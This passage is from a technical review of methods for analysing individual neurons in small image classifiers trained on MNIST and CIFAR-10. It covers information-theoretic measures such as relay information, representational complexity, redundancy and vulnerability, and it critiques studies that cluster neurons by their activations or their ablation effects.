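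Amjad and colleagues give both cases as reasons why scores for single neurons are not enough. In their MNIST networks, single-neuron scores rise with depth. This is a sign of overlap, because a whole layer cannot hold more information about the digit than the layer before it.

### Relay information

Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for the group of neurons that carries each digit. They trained a fully connected MNIST network to 96% accuracy, with one hidden layer of 20 tanh neurons, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1.

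To test the method, they also needed a network in which they already knew which neurons carried which digit. They trained ten tiny networks, one per digit, to tell that digit from the other nine. Each had two hidden neurons and one output. They stopped training at 98% accuracy, compared with about 90% for always answering "no". They then combined the ten, without further training, into one network with 20 hidden neurons and ten outputs. The weights between the original networks are zero, so exactly two hidden neurons feed the output for each digit.

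Everything the network's answer reveals about the digit has to pass through the hidden layer. Let $Y$ be the digit shown, $\hat Y$ the network's answer, $S$ a group of hidden neurons and $O$ the other hidden neurons. The relay information of $S$ is the information that $Y$, $\hat Y$ and $S$ share, given $O$:

$$I_R(S) = I(Y;\hat Y;S\mid O) = I(Y;\hat Y\mid O) - I(Y;\hat Y\mid O,S)$$

The first term is the information the answer gives about the digit when we already know the outputs of the other neurons. The second is the information it gives when we know the outputs of the whole layer, which should be close to zero because the answer depends only on those outputs. If $S$ is the whole layer, relay information is the information the answer gives about the digit. At 96% accuracy, with the errors spread evenly, that is about 2.95 of the 3.32 bits needed to name a digit. To study one digit, Hintze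 and Adami replace $Y$ and $\hat Y$ with yes-or-no versions, such as "is it a 4?" and "did the network answer 4?". A group can then relay at most 0.47 bits about that digit, which is the entropy of the first question.

Relay information is conditioned on the other neurons to remove the contribution of idle ones that merely copy a useful neuron. A alone has 1 bit of relay information in the exclusive-or pair but none in the copied pair, where B supplies the same information. As a side effect, two copies that both feed the output would each score zero, although the pair scores 1 bit.

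### Two values per neuron

Estimating these quantities requires counting how often each pattern of outputs occurs, so Hintze and Adami reduced each neuron's output to two values. They used k-means clustering, which here finds two centre values for each neuron and assigns each output to the nearer one, instead of cutting at zero or at the median.

The choice of cut can matter a lot. Suppose a neuron outputs about 0.9 on every 4 and about −0.9, with small random variations, on everything else. K-means separates the 4s from the rest, so the on-off version keeps all 0.47 bits about whether the digit is a 4. A cut at the median puts half of the images on each side, so the upper half contains all the 4s and four ninths of the other images, and the on-off version keeps only 0.11 bits.

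### Removing neurons greedily

Twenty neurons can form 1,048,575 groups. To avoid checking them all, Hintze and Adami used a greedy procedure, which takes the best available step each time. They ran it separately for each digit.

1. Put all 20 neurons in the group $S$.
2. For each neuron in $S$, compute the relay information that the group would have without it.
3. Permanently remove the neuron whose loss costs the least.
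4. Repeat from step 2 until one neuron is left.

This takes 210 evaluations. For all ten digits it ran in about 30 seconds on a desktop computer, compared with about 24 hours for checking every group.

Hintze and Adami give an argument for why removing one neuron at a time is usually safe. Let $R$ be the neurons that remain after removing A and B. The information about the answer that disappears with the pair is

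$$I(\hat Y;A,B\mid R) = I(\hat Y;B\mid R) + I(\hat Y;A\mid B,R)$$

The last term is the information lost by removing A alone, so removing a pair never loses less information than removing either member. The procedure therefore cannot miss a pair whose removal would lose less than removing the best single neuron. Copies are a problem because removing the first loses nothing but may make the second indispensable. If three neurons hold the same information as two others, the procedure may keep either set. This reasoning applies to the information that the remaining neurons hold. It does not carry over directly to relay information, whose conditional formula scores copies the opposite way.

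In the exhaustive search, fewer than 0.9% of groups held more relay information than the greedy choice. That is a good result for so little computing, but it means that up to about 9,400 of the roughly one million groups still held more.

### What the networks turned out to contain

Hintze and Adami scored each neuron's essentiality and importance. Essentiality is the relay information lost when only that neuron is removed from the full layer. Importance is the total information lost as neurons are removed in sequence, up to and including that neuron. They use a running total because removing one member of a tightly linked group can destroy all the information at once, so that removing the other members appears to have no effect. But as long as each removal loses some information, the last neuron removed always gets the highest importance. Every digit will then seem to have at least one very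 important neuron, even if all 20 contribute equally.

In the composite network, the scores identified the correct two neurons for each digit. One neuron had high importance but zero essentiality for 1s, so other neurons supplied the same information. This control shows that the method can find separate groups when they exist, but the test is easy because the zero weights alone would reveal which neurons feed which output.

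In the ordinary network, information about each digit was spread over many neurons, the groups for different digits overlapped, and many neurons with high importance were not essential. Hintze and Adami call this informational smearing. They present one network of each kind and report that others they trained differed only marginally.

They then fixed groups of neurons at zero and measured how much worse the network classified each digit. Larger groups tend to hold more relay information, and zeroing them also tends to do more damage, so the analysis included group size as a second predictor. Relay information explained at least 75% of the variance in the damage in the composite network and at least 45% in the ordinary one, and it was a much stronger predictor than group size. The statistical test behind that comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the million or so groups are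 all drawn from the same 20 neurons and so are far from independent.

More than half of the variance in the ordinary network could remain unexplained. One reason may be that each neuron's output is reduced to two values, while the network uses the full range. Another may be that zero is the middle of a tanh neuron's range, so fixing the neuron at zero does not necessarily switch it off.

*Robustness of Sparsely Distributed Representations to Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Sardar, Khan and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to many more networks of the same size, 100 for each dropout rate. The researchers used the table of neurons and digits to calculate a smearing score, which is high when neurons contribute to many digits. Dropout increased smearing over a wide range of rates. When they shifted every pixel of the test images slightly in the direction that raises the network's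 error, the less smeared networks kept more of their accuracy. This link between smearing and accuracy is only a correlation. The smearing score also depends on the width of the layer, so it cannot be used to compare networks of different sizes.

### How many neurons must be read together

Relay information identifies a group of neurons but doesn't show how information about the class is distributed among them. In *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022) asked how many neurons one has to read at the same time to obtain a typical piece of that information.

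They used partial information decomposition, which divides the information in a pair of neurons, A and B, into four parts: what either can supply (redundancy), what only A can supply, what only B can supply, and what requires both (synergy). Mutual information gives only three numbers, for A, for B and for the pair, which can't determine four unknowns. Subtracting the two single scores from the joint score gives synergy minus redundancy. That is +1 bit for the exclusive-or pair and −1 bit for the copies, but a pair with equal amounts of both would score 0. The method therefore needs a separate definition of redundancy, and researchers have proposed several that give different answers.

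With more neurons there are many more parts. Some information might be available either from neuron 3 alone or from neurons 1 and 2 together. Let $\Pi_\alpha$ be the amount of information in part $\alpha$, and $m_\alpha$ the smallest number of neurons that supply it, which is 1 in this example. Ehrlich and colleagues define representational complexity as the average

$$C = \frac{1}{I(T;Y)}\sum_\alpha \Pi_\alpha\, m_\alpha$$

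where $T$ stands for the outputs of the whole layer. Their examples with equally common labels show how it behaves.

| Encoding | C |
|---|---|
| Four labels, with one neuron for each | 1 |
| Four labels written as two binary digits, each stored in two neurons | 1.21 |
| Sixteen labels written as four binary digits, one neuron each | 1.67 |
| Exclusive-or of two neurons | 1.89 |

Identifying one of the sixteen labels takes all four neurons, but $C$ is well below 4 because fewer neurons are enough to provide some of the information, such as whether the label is odd. For the exclusive-or pair, $C$ is below 2 because of the definition of redundancy that Ehrlich and colleagues chose.

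They also object to the common practice of rounding a network's outputs after training, as Hintze and Adami do with their two-value scheme. An ordinary network's outputs are so finely graded that almost every image produces its own pattern. In principle that pattern identifies the image and therefore its label, so every layer holds all the information about the label, whatever the training, and any other figure comes from the rounding. Ehrlich and colleagues avoided the problem by training networks whose neurons could output only eight different values. Amjad and colleagues found that finer rounding barely changed their rankings, which suggests that the objection is more serious for absolute amounts of information than for the order of neurons within a layer.

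Their MNIST network was fully connected, narrowed to three successive layers of five neurons, and reached about 95% test accuracy. Over 20 training runs, $C$ fell during training and was lower in each successive layer, so single neurons became more informative on their own. Their CIFAR-10 network had three convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones and reached 69% test accuracy. They analysed only its last two hidden layers, again with five neurons each, where $C$ ended close to 1. Those layers feed the ten class scores almost directly, so the result does not show how convolutional channels share information.

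A low $C$ leaves one important question open. It equals 1 if a single neuron holds the information, so that removing it would destroy the classification, and also if five copies hold it, so that removing any one would change nothing. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, separate the two cases with a pair of averages:

$$\bar r = \frac{\sum_i I(T_i;Y)}{I(T;Y)} \qquad\qquad \bar v = \frac{\sum_i I(T_i;Y\mid T_{-i})}{I(T;Y)}$$

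Here $T_i$ is the output of neuron $i$ and $T_{-i}$ the outputs of all the others. The degree of redundancy, $\bar r$, is the average number of neurons that can each supply a piece of information alone. The degree of vulnerability, $\bar v$, is the average number of neurons that are each needed to obtain a piece of information. The copied pair has $\bar r = 2$ and $\bar v = 0$, and the exclusive-or pair has $\bar r = 0$ and $\bar v = 2$. Neither average depends on how redundancy is defined. In a network that makes no mistakes, the term for neuron $i$ in the sum for $\bar v$ equals that neuron's relay information.

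Gutknecht and colleagues trained MNIST networks similar to Ehrlich and colleagues' and found that vulnerability fell during training and that redundancy ended higher in the two deeper five-neuron layers than in the first. They also fixed each neuron at zero and compared the resulting loss of accuracy with the neuron's vulnerability. The rank correlation was 0.72 over all three layers, and 0.47, 0.61 and 0.83 within the individual layers. The size of a neuron's weights mostly did not predict this loss, although earlier work on larger networks had found it a useful predictor.

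They also trained networks while silencing one random neuron of a chosen layer at every step. This reduced that layer's vulnerability roughly a hundredfold without affecting accuracy. Removing a neuron from the layer afterwards lowered accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 to 16.9 points in ordinary networks. The results fit Sardar and colleagues' finding that dropout, which makes neurons unreliable during training, spreads information out across neurons.

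A neuron with zero vulnerability may still be unsafe to remove. Even if the other neurons hold all the information about the digit, the network's fixed weights may not be set up to use it. Averages can also hide how neurons share information. If a layer consists of one exclusive-or pair and one copied pair, with each pair holding a different bit, then $\bar r$ and $\bar v$ are both 1, the same as if each piece of information sat in exactly one neuron.

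### Neurons as reasons

Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, give each neuron a formal role borrowed from philosophy. A neuron is a reason that counts for or against claims such as "the image shows a 3", with a certain strength. They treat the neuron's activation $a(x)$ on an image as evidence, multiplying the probability of that image by $e^{a(x)}$ and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. The strength is half the logarithm of the factor by which the odds of the claim rise. If all the images start out equally likely, this simplifies to

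$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\text{average of } e^{a(x)} \text{ over images for which the claim is true}}{\text{average of } e^{a(x)} \text{ over the other images}}$$

The invented neuron from earlier, which outputs about 6 on 4s and 9s and about 2 on the other digits, would get a strength of 1.0 for "4", 2.0 for "4 or 9" and −1.3 for "7". The method can give a neuron a strength for any combination of digits, which suits neurons that respond to several. But the negative strength for "7" would make this neuron count as evidence against 7s, although deleting it lowers accuracy on 7s by 37 points.

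The strength is closer to class selectivity than to mutual information. Doubling all of a neuron's outputs and halving its outgoing weights would leave the network's behavior and the neuron's mutual information with the class unchanged, but would raise its strength for "4 or 9" from 2 to 4. The exponential also makes the highest activations dominate the averages. So comparing strengths between layers is as risky as comparing mutual information between them.

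Hornischer and Leitgeb tested the method on a convolutional MNIST network with over 99% accuracy, using 1,024 test images. Strengths were low in the early layers and higher near the output, where each output neuron counted strongly for its own digit and against the others. Then, in a fully connected layer of 128 neurons, they took the 20 that counted most strongly against the digit in the image and changed each activation from $a$ to $m - 3a$, where $m$ is the neuron's average. For every digit except 1, the network stopped giving the correct answer every time. Making it answer with a chosen wrong digit was harder. Changing the 20 neurons that counted most strongly for that digit worked about 60% of the time for seven of the ten digits.

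These results show that the chosen neurons affect the answer, but they do not establish that the strengths identified the right ones. Hornischer and Leitgeb report no comparison with 20 random neurons, and such large changes to almost a sixth of the layer might disrupt many answers whichever neurons were chosen. Causing a specific wrong answer is better evidence, since random changes should rarely do that. Hornischer and Leitgeb also trained the same network from three random starting points and found that the neurons counting for or against 3s differed each time, so a neuron's position in the design does not determine its role. Their other experiments used census records and film reviews, so the method remains untested on CIFAR-10.

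### More patterns than images

Most of these methods work only on small layers, for two reasons. The first is the number of quantities to compute. A full partial information decomposition has 7,579 parts for five neurons and over 7.8 million for six, which is why Ehrlich and colleagues stopped at five. For wider layers, they treat groups of neurons as single units. If each group contains $d$ neurons, the true complexity lies between the grouped value and $d$ times that value. This range is still informative for pairs, but with 100 neurons in five groups of 20, the upper limit is 20 times the lower one. Analysing five randomly chosen neurons instead gives no limits, because the neurons left out may hold copies of the same information or the missing part of a combination.

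Gutknecht and colleagues' averages remove this obstacle, because the number of quantities to compute grows only linearly with the number of neurons. They computed the averages for layers with up to 2,048 outputs in a convolutional network that compresses and reconstructs photographs of faces. Hintze and Adami's greedy procedure also scales fairly well, and they estimate that it could handle 1,000 neurons in a day.

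The other obstacle is the number of images. Twenty on-off neurons have $2^{20}$, or about a million, possible patterns, and MNIST has 60,000 training images. When $M$ patterns are possible and there are $N$ images, the estimated entropy is too low by roughly

$$\frac{M-1}{2N\ln 2}$$

bits. For 20 neurons this comes to 12.6 bits, far more than the 3.32 bits there are to measure. Hintze and Adami reply that a trained network uses very few of the possible patterns. They measured the entropy of the whole hidden layer at 3.319 bits, which corresponds to about ten equally common patterns, and with $M = 10$ the error is negligible. That entropy seems remarkably low. It leaves hardly any room for different images of the same digit to produce different patterns, and a layer with more variety would not be protected in this way.

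In wide layers the problem becomes severe. Suppose a layer of 100 neurons produces a different on-off pattern for each of the 60,000 images. Each pattern then occurs once, with one label, so the layer appears to carry complete information about the digit, and would appear to even if the labels were shuffled at random. Every neuron would also have zero vulnerability, because the other 99 would usually still identify the image. This may be why Gutknecht and colleagues found practically zero vulnerability in every layer of the face network throughout training when the bottleneck had 128 neurons. Shuffling the labels and repeating the measurement is a simple check, since any information that remains is an artefact.

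Small groups of neurons avoid the problem because two on-off neurons and ten digits make only 40 combinations, with an average of 1,500 MNIST training images for each. Measuring every pair in a layer of 100 neurons is feasible and would reveal both copies and exclusive-or pairs, but it would miss information that only groups of three or more neurons carry jointly. Ehrlich and colleagues warn that these larger groups matter most early in training, when representational complexity is still high.

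## Grouping neurons that respond alike

Comparing the responses of every pair of neurons in a layer of 100 gives thousands of numbers, too many to take in at once. Clustering condenses them by sorting the neurons into groups with similar responses. If twelve neurons respond almost identically to every image, one description may be enough for all twelve. But evidence from MNIST suggests that neurons with similar responses often affect the network's answer differently.

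### From activations to groups

The basic recipe has four steps.

1. Run a set of images through the trained network and record every neuron's activation on each. With 10,000 test images and 100 neurons, this gives a table of 10,000 rows and 100 columns.
2. Describe each neuron by its column or, more compactly, by its average activation on each class. For MNIST or CIFAR-10 the short version has ten numbers.
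3. Choose a measure of how far apart two descriptions are.
4. Put neurons with similar descriptions into the same group.

The class averages take less computation to compare but lose information. Suppose one neuron responds only to 7s with a crossbar, another responds only to 7s without one, and the two kinds are equally common. Both neurons have the same ten averages and end up in the same group, although they never respond to the same image. Their full columns have a correlation of about −0.05, so grouping by full columns would separate them. Krug (2024), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Analysis and Visualization of Deep Neural Networks*, averages over any predefined group of related inputs, so a researcher who had marked the crossbars could average over the two kinds of 7 separately.

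The choice of measure in step 3 matters just as much. Here are three hypothetical pairs of MNIST neurons. For each pair, $r$ is the correlation between the two neurons' activations, and the overlap is the number of images that activate both neurons divided by the number that activate at least one.

| Pair of neurons | $1-r$ | $1-\lvert r\rvert$ | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both respond only to 4s, one twice as strongly | 0 | 0 | 1 |
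| One responds only to 4s, the other to everything except 4s | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| One responds only to 4s, the other only to 9s | 1.11 | 0.89 | 0 |

The neurons in the second pair carry exactly the same information about the digit. The first measure places them as far apart as possible, and the second treats them as identical. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) uses the overlap, recording only whether each neuron is on or off for each image. Straight-line distance would separate even the first pair, although the network could cancel the difference by halving one neuron's outgoing weights.

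Step 4 usually uses k-means, which Hintze and Adami applied to the outputs of one neuron at a time. It works the same way when each item is a list of several numbers. For example, it can sort three neurons from a CIFAR-10 network into two groups based on their average activations on three of the classes.

| Neuron | Automobile | Truck | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 0 |
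| C | 0 | 1 | 4 |

1. Pick two starting centres, say the positions of A and B.
2. Assign each neuron to the nearer centre. The squared distance from C is 50 to the first and 48 to the second, so C joins B.
3. Move each centre to the average of its group. The first stays at (5, 4, 0) and the second moves to (2, 3, 2).
4. Assign the neurons again. B is now at a squared distance of 2 from the first centre and 12 from the second, so it switches. C stays where it is.
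5. Repeat until no neuron changes group. Here the next round changes nothing, and the groups are A with B, and C alone.

No step of k-means increases the total squared distance between the neurons and their group centres, so the procedure always stops. It can stop at a poor grouping, so people usually run it from several starting points. Minimising the total doesn't give the right number of groups, because the lowest achievable total never rises when a group is added and reaches zero when every neuron has its own. Mean-shift, an alternative, repeatedly moves each neuron's description to the average of the descriptions within a fixed radius, then groups the neurons that end up in the same place. The number of groups doesn't have to be chosen in advance, but the radius largely determines how many it finds.

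### Clusters in CIFAR-10 classifiers

*Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2016) introduced CNNVis, an interactive tool for inspecting convolutional networks. CNNVis represents each neuron by its average activation on the training images of each class, then clusters the neurons in each layer with k-means or mean-shift. For each cluster, it displays a few neurons near the centre, with the image patches that activated them most. The paper's main example was a CIFAR-10 network with ten convolutional and two fully connected layers and an error rate of 11.3%.

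The method assumes that neurons with similar activations have similar roles. This did not always hold in the early layers, where an expert using the tool found a colour-patch detector in a cluster of stripe detectors and dragged it to another cluster by hand. Class averages probably make such mistakes common in these layers, since a colour and a stripe can each appear about equally often in all ten classes.

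The clusters near the output were more informative. The expert called a cluster impure if the patches that most activated its neurons came from different classes, such as automobiles and trucks. Impure clusters were rarer in deeper layers. The expert then compared versions of the network with different shapes.

| Network | Test error | What the clusters showed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.3% | Only pure clusters in the last convolutional layer |
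| Seven convolutional layers instead of ten | 11.9% | Many more impure clusters in the last convolutional layer |
| Four times as wide | 12.3% | Near-duplicate neurons in the early layers |
| A quarter as wide | 17.4% | Several impure clusters in the last convolutional layer |

In another case, training had stalled with the loss at around 2.0. The tool showed clusters of neurons whose activation was zero on every class, and their share grew with depth. Most of the weights were negative, so the ReLUs received negative inputs and output zero, which stopped the neurons from learning. Adding batch normalisation fixed the problem and reduced the error to 9.4%.

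One could have ranked the networks from their error rates alone, but not identified the layer with the redundant or silent neurons. However, these case studies are weak evidence about what neurons do, because each records one expert's reading of the display and some members of the expert team were also co-authors. It is also unsurprising that the clear clusters near the output corresponded to classes, since the clustering used only class averages.

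*What do CNN neurons learn* (Dai, 2020) combines grouping with a search for the channels that matter to one class. Its procedure builds a tree from the images of that class, using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

1. Describe each image by the activations of all the filters in one layer.
2. Find the two most similar images, using cosine similarity.
3. Find the critical filter, the one whose removal from both descriptions lowers their similarity most. Attach it to the pair and exclude it from later steps for that branch.
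4. Replace the pair with its average and repeat.

Suppose three filters output 4, 1 and 2 on one image of a horse and 4, 2 and 0 on another. The cosine similarity between the two sets of outputs is 0.88. Removing the first filter lowers it to 0.45, while removing either of the others raises it slightly, so the first filter is critical. In Dai's tree for horses, branches near the root seemed to stand for a head or a torso, and branches further out for a mane, a neck or the horse's posture.

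A person has to name the tree's nodes by looking at pictures, and Dai acknowledges that the order of the filters is only approximate. The tree also compares horses only with other horses, so a critical filter could respond to anything that horse pictures tend to share, including grass, or to a body shape that deer have too.

### Maps of neurons

A researcher can also look for groups by drawing the neurons as points on a plane, with similar ones close together. *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks* (Rauber, Fadel and colleagues, 2016) does this for the 512 neurons in the last hidden layer, which is fully connected, of a convolutional MNIST network. The distance between two neurons is $1-|r|$ over 2,000 test images, and multidimensional scaling places the points so that distances on the plane match these distances as closely as possible.

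The trained network was 99.6% accurate. Its map showed no clear pattern apart from a few ill-defined clumps. Rauber and colleagues then coloured each neuron by how well it separated 8s from the other digits, using a score computed from many randomised decision trees. The neurons that separated 8s best all lay close together in the trained network but were scattered in the same network before training. The result was the same for the other nine digits.

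Part of this result follows from the arithmetic of correlations. If two neurons each have a correlation of $\rho$ with the fact that the image shows an 8, their correlation with each other is at least

$$2\rho^2 - 1$$

For $\rho = 0.9$ the lower limit is 0.62, so any two neurons that track 8s this closely must be near each other on the map. For $\rho = 0.5$ it is −0.5, which allows them to be unrelated. So the map mainly shows that training produced neurons closely tied to single digits. It is weaker evidence that those neurons form a separate group, since the uncoloured map had no obvious boundary around them.

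The groups were much clearer for SVHN, a set of colour photographs of house numbers. The neurons of the last hidden layer split almost completely into groups for the ten digits. One neuron responded mainly to 3s on a light background, which the network separated from 3s on a dark background. For CIFAR-10, Rauber and colleagues published a map of the images but none of the neurons.

### Three colourings of the same map

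The group that had deleted neurons one at a time from a thirty-neuron MNIST network later compared neurons' activity, selectivity and the effects of deleting them in a larger network. In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) used a network with three convolutional layers of 64 filters each, two fully connected layers of 512 neurons and ten outputs. They trained separate copies on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and Kuzushiji-MNIST, which contains handwritten Japanese characters in the same format as MNIST. The copies reached 99.0%, 91.2% and 95.3% accuracy, respectively.

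Here a neuron in a convolutional layer is one position in a channel, so the network has 17,280 neurons. Meyes and colleagues recorded each neuron's activations on 9,984 test images and used UMAP to represent each neuron as a point on a plane. UMAP links each item to its nearest neighbours, then arranges the points so that linked ones stay close. The researchers then coloured the map in three ways.

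- By activity: how strongly each neuron responds to one example image.
- By class selectivity: which class each neuron favours and by how much.
- By ablation effect: which class suffers most when the neuron is deleted, and how specific the damage is.

For the last colouring they defined ablation effect selectivity, which has the same form as class selectivity but uses changes in accuracy instead of activations:

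$$\text{AES} = \frac{\Delta_{\max} - \Delta_{\text{else}}}{\Delta_{\max} + \Delta_{\text{else}}}$$

Here $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest change in accuracy on any class when the neuron is deleted, and $\Delta_{\text{else}}$ is the average change on the other classes. If deleting a neuron lowers accuracy by 4 points on 7s and by an average of 1 point on the other digits, its AES is 3/5, or 0.6.

The last two colourings would mark the invented neuron from the first section differently, one as a neuron for 4s or 9s and the other as a neuron for 7s. It responds equally strongly to 4s and 9s, and less to other digits, with a class selectivity of 0.42, but deleting it mainly harms recognition of 7s. The small losses on 4s and 9s cancel the gain on 2s, so the average change on digits other than 7 is zero, and its AES is 1, for 7s.

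AES is a flawed measure of importance because it is a ratio and ignores the size of the damage. A neuron also scores 1 if deleting it causes a single extra error on a 7 and no other change. When some classes gain accuracy and others lose it, the denominator can come close to zero and the score can become huge. Meyes and colleagues divided all scores by the largest one to deal with this, so a few extreme neurons can make the rest look unimportant.

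The three colourings gave different groups. Meyes and colleagues show this mainly on Fashion-MNIST. An example image of trousers and one of a pullover activated different clusters of neurons. The neurons most active on the trousers image, those most selective for trousers, and those whose deletion mattered most for trousers were all in different places. More than twice as many neurons were most selective for trousers as for pullovers, and almost three times as many had their most specific deletion effect on trousers as on pullovers. They report similar patterns on Kuzushiji-MNIST and, in an appendix, on MNIST. They conclude that no single measure adequately describes a neuron's role.

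The conclusion seems right, but the maps support it less strongly than they appear to. The activity colouring uses one image, while the selectivity colouring averages over a class, so some disagreement is inevitable. The ablation colouring is coarser, because deleting a filter removes its channel at every position at once. All the neurons in a channel therefore get the same score, even when they respond differently because they receive input from different parts of the image. Meyes and colleagues put the number of neurons sharing a score at 25, but a total of 17,280 neurons implies 196, 49 and 9 positions per channel in the three convolutional layers. Either way, the 16,256 convolutional points on the map, 94% of the total, come from only 192 deletions. Meyes and colleagues also compared the groups by eye, without measuring how far the groups agreed.

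Meyes and colleagues got their clearest results on the MNIST network when they deleted a random half of the units in a layer, repeated this 100 times, and averaged the drop in accuracy. Accuracy fell most on 7s and least on 3s, although the two digits are about equally easy to separate in the raw images. For 2s and 7s, it fell most after deletions in the third convolutional layer, while for 1s, 8s and 9s the drop was more even across the three convolutional layers. They suggest that the network uses more of its capacity for 7s or represents 3s more redundantly.

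They also tested whether more neurons are devoted to classes that are easier to separate. Each correlation in this table is computed over ten classes.

| Data | Separability and number of selective neurons | Separability and number of neurons with a class-specific deletion effect |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.28 (p = 0.44) | −0.31 (p = 0.38) |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST | 0.30 (p = 0.40) | 0.50 (p = 0.14) |
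| Fashion-MNIST | 0.61 (p = 0.06) | 0.68 (p = 0.03) |

There is no sign of a link on MNIST. The Fashion-MNIST result is fragile because it is the only one of the paper's nine such correlations with a p-value below 0.05.

### Alike in response, different in effect

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, put numbers on the disagreement that Meyes and colleagues had judged by eye. They trained 270 fully connected MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, varying the dropout rate and the penalties on large weights, and kept the 249 that reached 80% accuracy. In each hidden layer they measured the similarity of every pair of neurons in several ways. Upstream measures compare how the neurons respond to images, for example by the size of the covariance between their activations. Downstream measures compare how the neurons affect the output, for example

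$$S_{ij} = \bigg|\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{c} \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial h_i}\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial h_j}\,\bigg|$$

where $K$ is the number of images, $y_c$ is the score for digit $c$ and $h_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$. In the last hidden layer the derivatives are just the outgoing weights. Suppose two neurons there both respond to the closed loop at the top of a 9, but one feeds only the score for 9 and the other only the score for 8. Their covariance is high, while their downstream similarity is zero.

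To form groups, Lange and colleagues maximised a score from network science called modularity:

$$Q = \sum_g \big(e_g - a_g^2\big)$$

Here $e_g$ is the share of all similarity that lies between members of group $g$, and $a_g$ is the share that involves any of its members, with links to other groups counted as half. If four neurons form two pairs, with similarity only inside the pairs, grouping them by pairs gives $Q = 2(0.5 - 0.25) = 0.5$, while putting all four in one group gives $Q = 0$. The search determines the number of groups, which was rarely more than six.

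The upstream measures largely agreed with each other on which neurons belonged together, and so did the downstream measures, but there was little agreement between the two families. The gap was only slightly smaller in trained networks than in 500 untrained ones. This is the best evidence on MNIST against assuming that neurons with similar activations have similar roles, although it covers only small fully connected networks.

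Dropout strengthened the groups more than any other setting did, although Lange and colleagues had expected it to weaken them by spreading functions over many neurons. The number of groups barely changed, but the neurons within a group became near-copies of each other, perhaps because one could then replace another that dropout had switched off. This agrees with earlier work that used information measures and found redundancy in MNIST networks trained with unreliable neurons. A layer with sharply defined groups may therefore just have many duplicate neurons.

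### Are the groups really there?

K-means returns as many groups as the researcher requests, even from neurons that form none. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, examined the 800 outputs of the last convolutional layer in a small MNIST network, which come from 25 positions in each of 32 channels. They compared the outputs by their responses to 50 test images of each digit. After ordinary training these neurons formed a continuum, with most responding to several digits to varying degrees. Any line between groups would have been arbitrary. (Neighbouring positions in a channel see overlapping parts of the image, which may account for some of the smoothness.)

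They then changed the training so that it also rewarded neurons with the same favourite digit for responding alike, and neurons with different favourites for responding differently. The neurons now formed sharply separated groups, one for each digit, and accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. A score for how closely the neurons' arrangement matched an ordinary network's fell from 0.96 to 0.50. The networks with groups were slightly less accurate on heavily blurred digits, at 28% against 32%. So an MNIST network can work equally well with or without distinct groups of neurons, and the absence of groups is weak evidence about how well it has learned. On CIFAR-10, however, Leavitt and Morcos found that encouraging selective channels reduced accuracy. MNIST may be easy enough that a network can meet the extra constraint without losing accuracy.

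*FlowGenesis* (Kazanskii, 2026) reported clearer groups of neurons in a network trained on Fashion-MNIST than in one trained on CIFAR-10. Kazanskii recorded activations on 1,000 test images, used half of them to form the groups and checked the groups on the other half. The method started with every neuron in its own group and repeatedly merged the two groups with the smallest average distance until at most five were left. The distance between two neurons was $1-r$, where $r$ is the correlation between their activations. On the held-out images, the Fashion-MNIST network had three prominent groups of strongly correlated neurons, while the CIFAR-10 network had smaller, less coherent groups and weaker correlations overall. Kazanskii suggests that clothes have regular shapes that encourage neurons to overlap, while the more varied photographs in CIFAR-10 lead to more varied responses.

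The network is unusual, however, so the comparison may not carry over to ordinary classifiers. It has no convolutional layers and takes the pixels as one long list. A sparsely connected population of neurons then feeds its activations back into itself for several steps before giving an answer. During training, neurons whose average activation keeps changing split in two, and inactive, unchanging ones disappear, leaving about 50 to 65 by the end. Final accuracy was about 87% on Fashion-MNIST but only 48% to 49% on CIFAR-10. The weak groups on CIFAR-10 may therefore reflect what the network failed to learn as much as the variety of the photographs. The comparison also rests on one representative network per dataset.

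Maps of neurons can also mislead, because a plane cannot show most patterns of distance accurately. If ten MNIST neurons each respond to only one digit, every pair is 0.89 apart by the measure $1-|r|$. On a flat page, at most three points can all be equally far from each other, so any map of the ten has to place some pairs closer than others, and a viewer might conclude that the neurons for 3s and 5s are related. UMAP is even less reliable for showing distances, because it is designed mainly to keep close neighbours together, and the gaps between clusters may mean little.

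Rauber and colleagues recommend checking the quality of a map, and of each region in it, before trusting any pattern. A simpler precaution is to cluster the full lists of activations and use the map only to display the result. Repeating the analysis with different numbers of groups and with new images would show which groups are stable, and repeating it on an untrained network would show which ones training produced.

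### Describing and testing a group

A stable group still needs a description. Neurons A and B in the k-means example both respond to automobiles and trucks, but so would detectors of wheels, roads or large boxy shapes. Clustering cannot distinguish these possibilities because it uses only the activations. However, a label that fits every neuron in the group is less likely to be an accident of one neuron's top images. The researcher still has to test the label on images that separate the possibilities, such as empty roads and wheels on their own.

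A group of similar neurons also may not matter to the network. The direct test is to delete the whole group and compare the damage with the damage from deleting the same number of random neurons in the same layer. This test would also catch near-copies that single deletions miss, because near-copies tend to fall into the same group. A layer sorted into ten groups needs only ten such deletions. None of these studies ran this test. Lange and colleagues' results give a reason to measure the damage on each digit separately, because neurons that respond to the same images may feed the scores of different digits.

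## Grouping neurons that are strongly connected

Researchers can group neurons by how strongly they are connected, instead of by how similarly they respond to images. If an MNIST network had one part that detected closed loops and another that detected straight strokes, the neurons in each part should have strong connections to each other and weak ones to the rest of the network.

### A trained network as a graph

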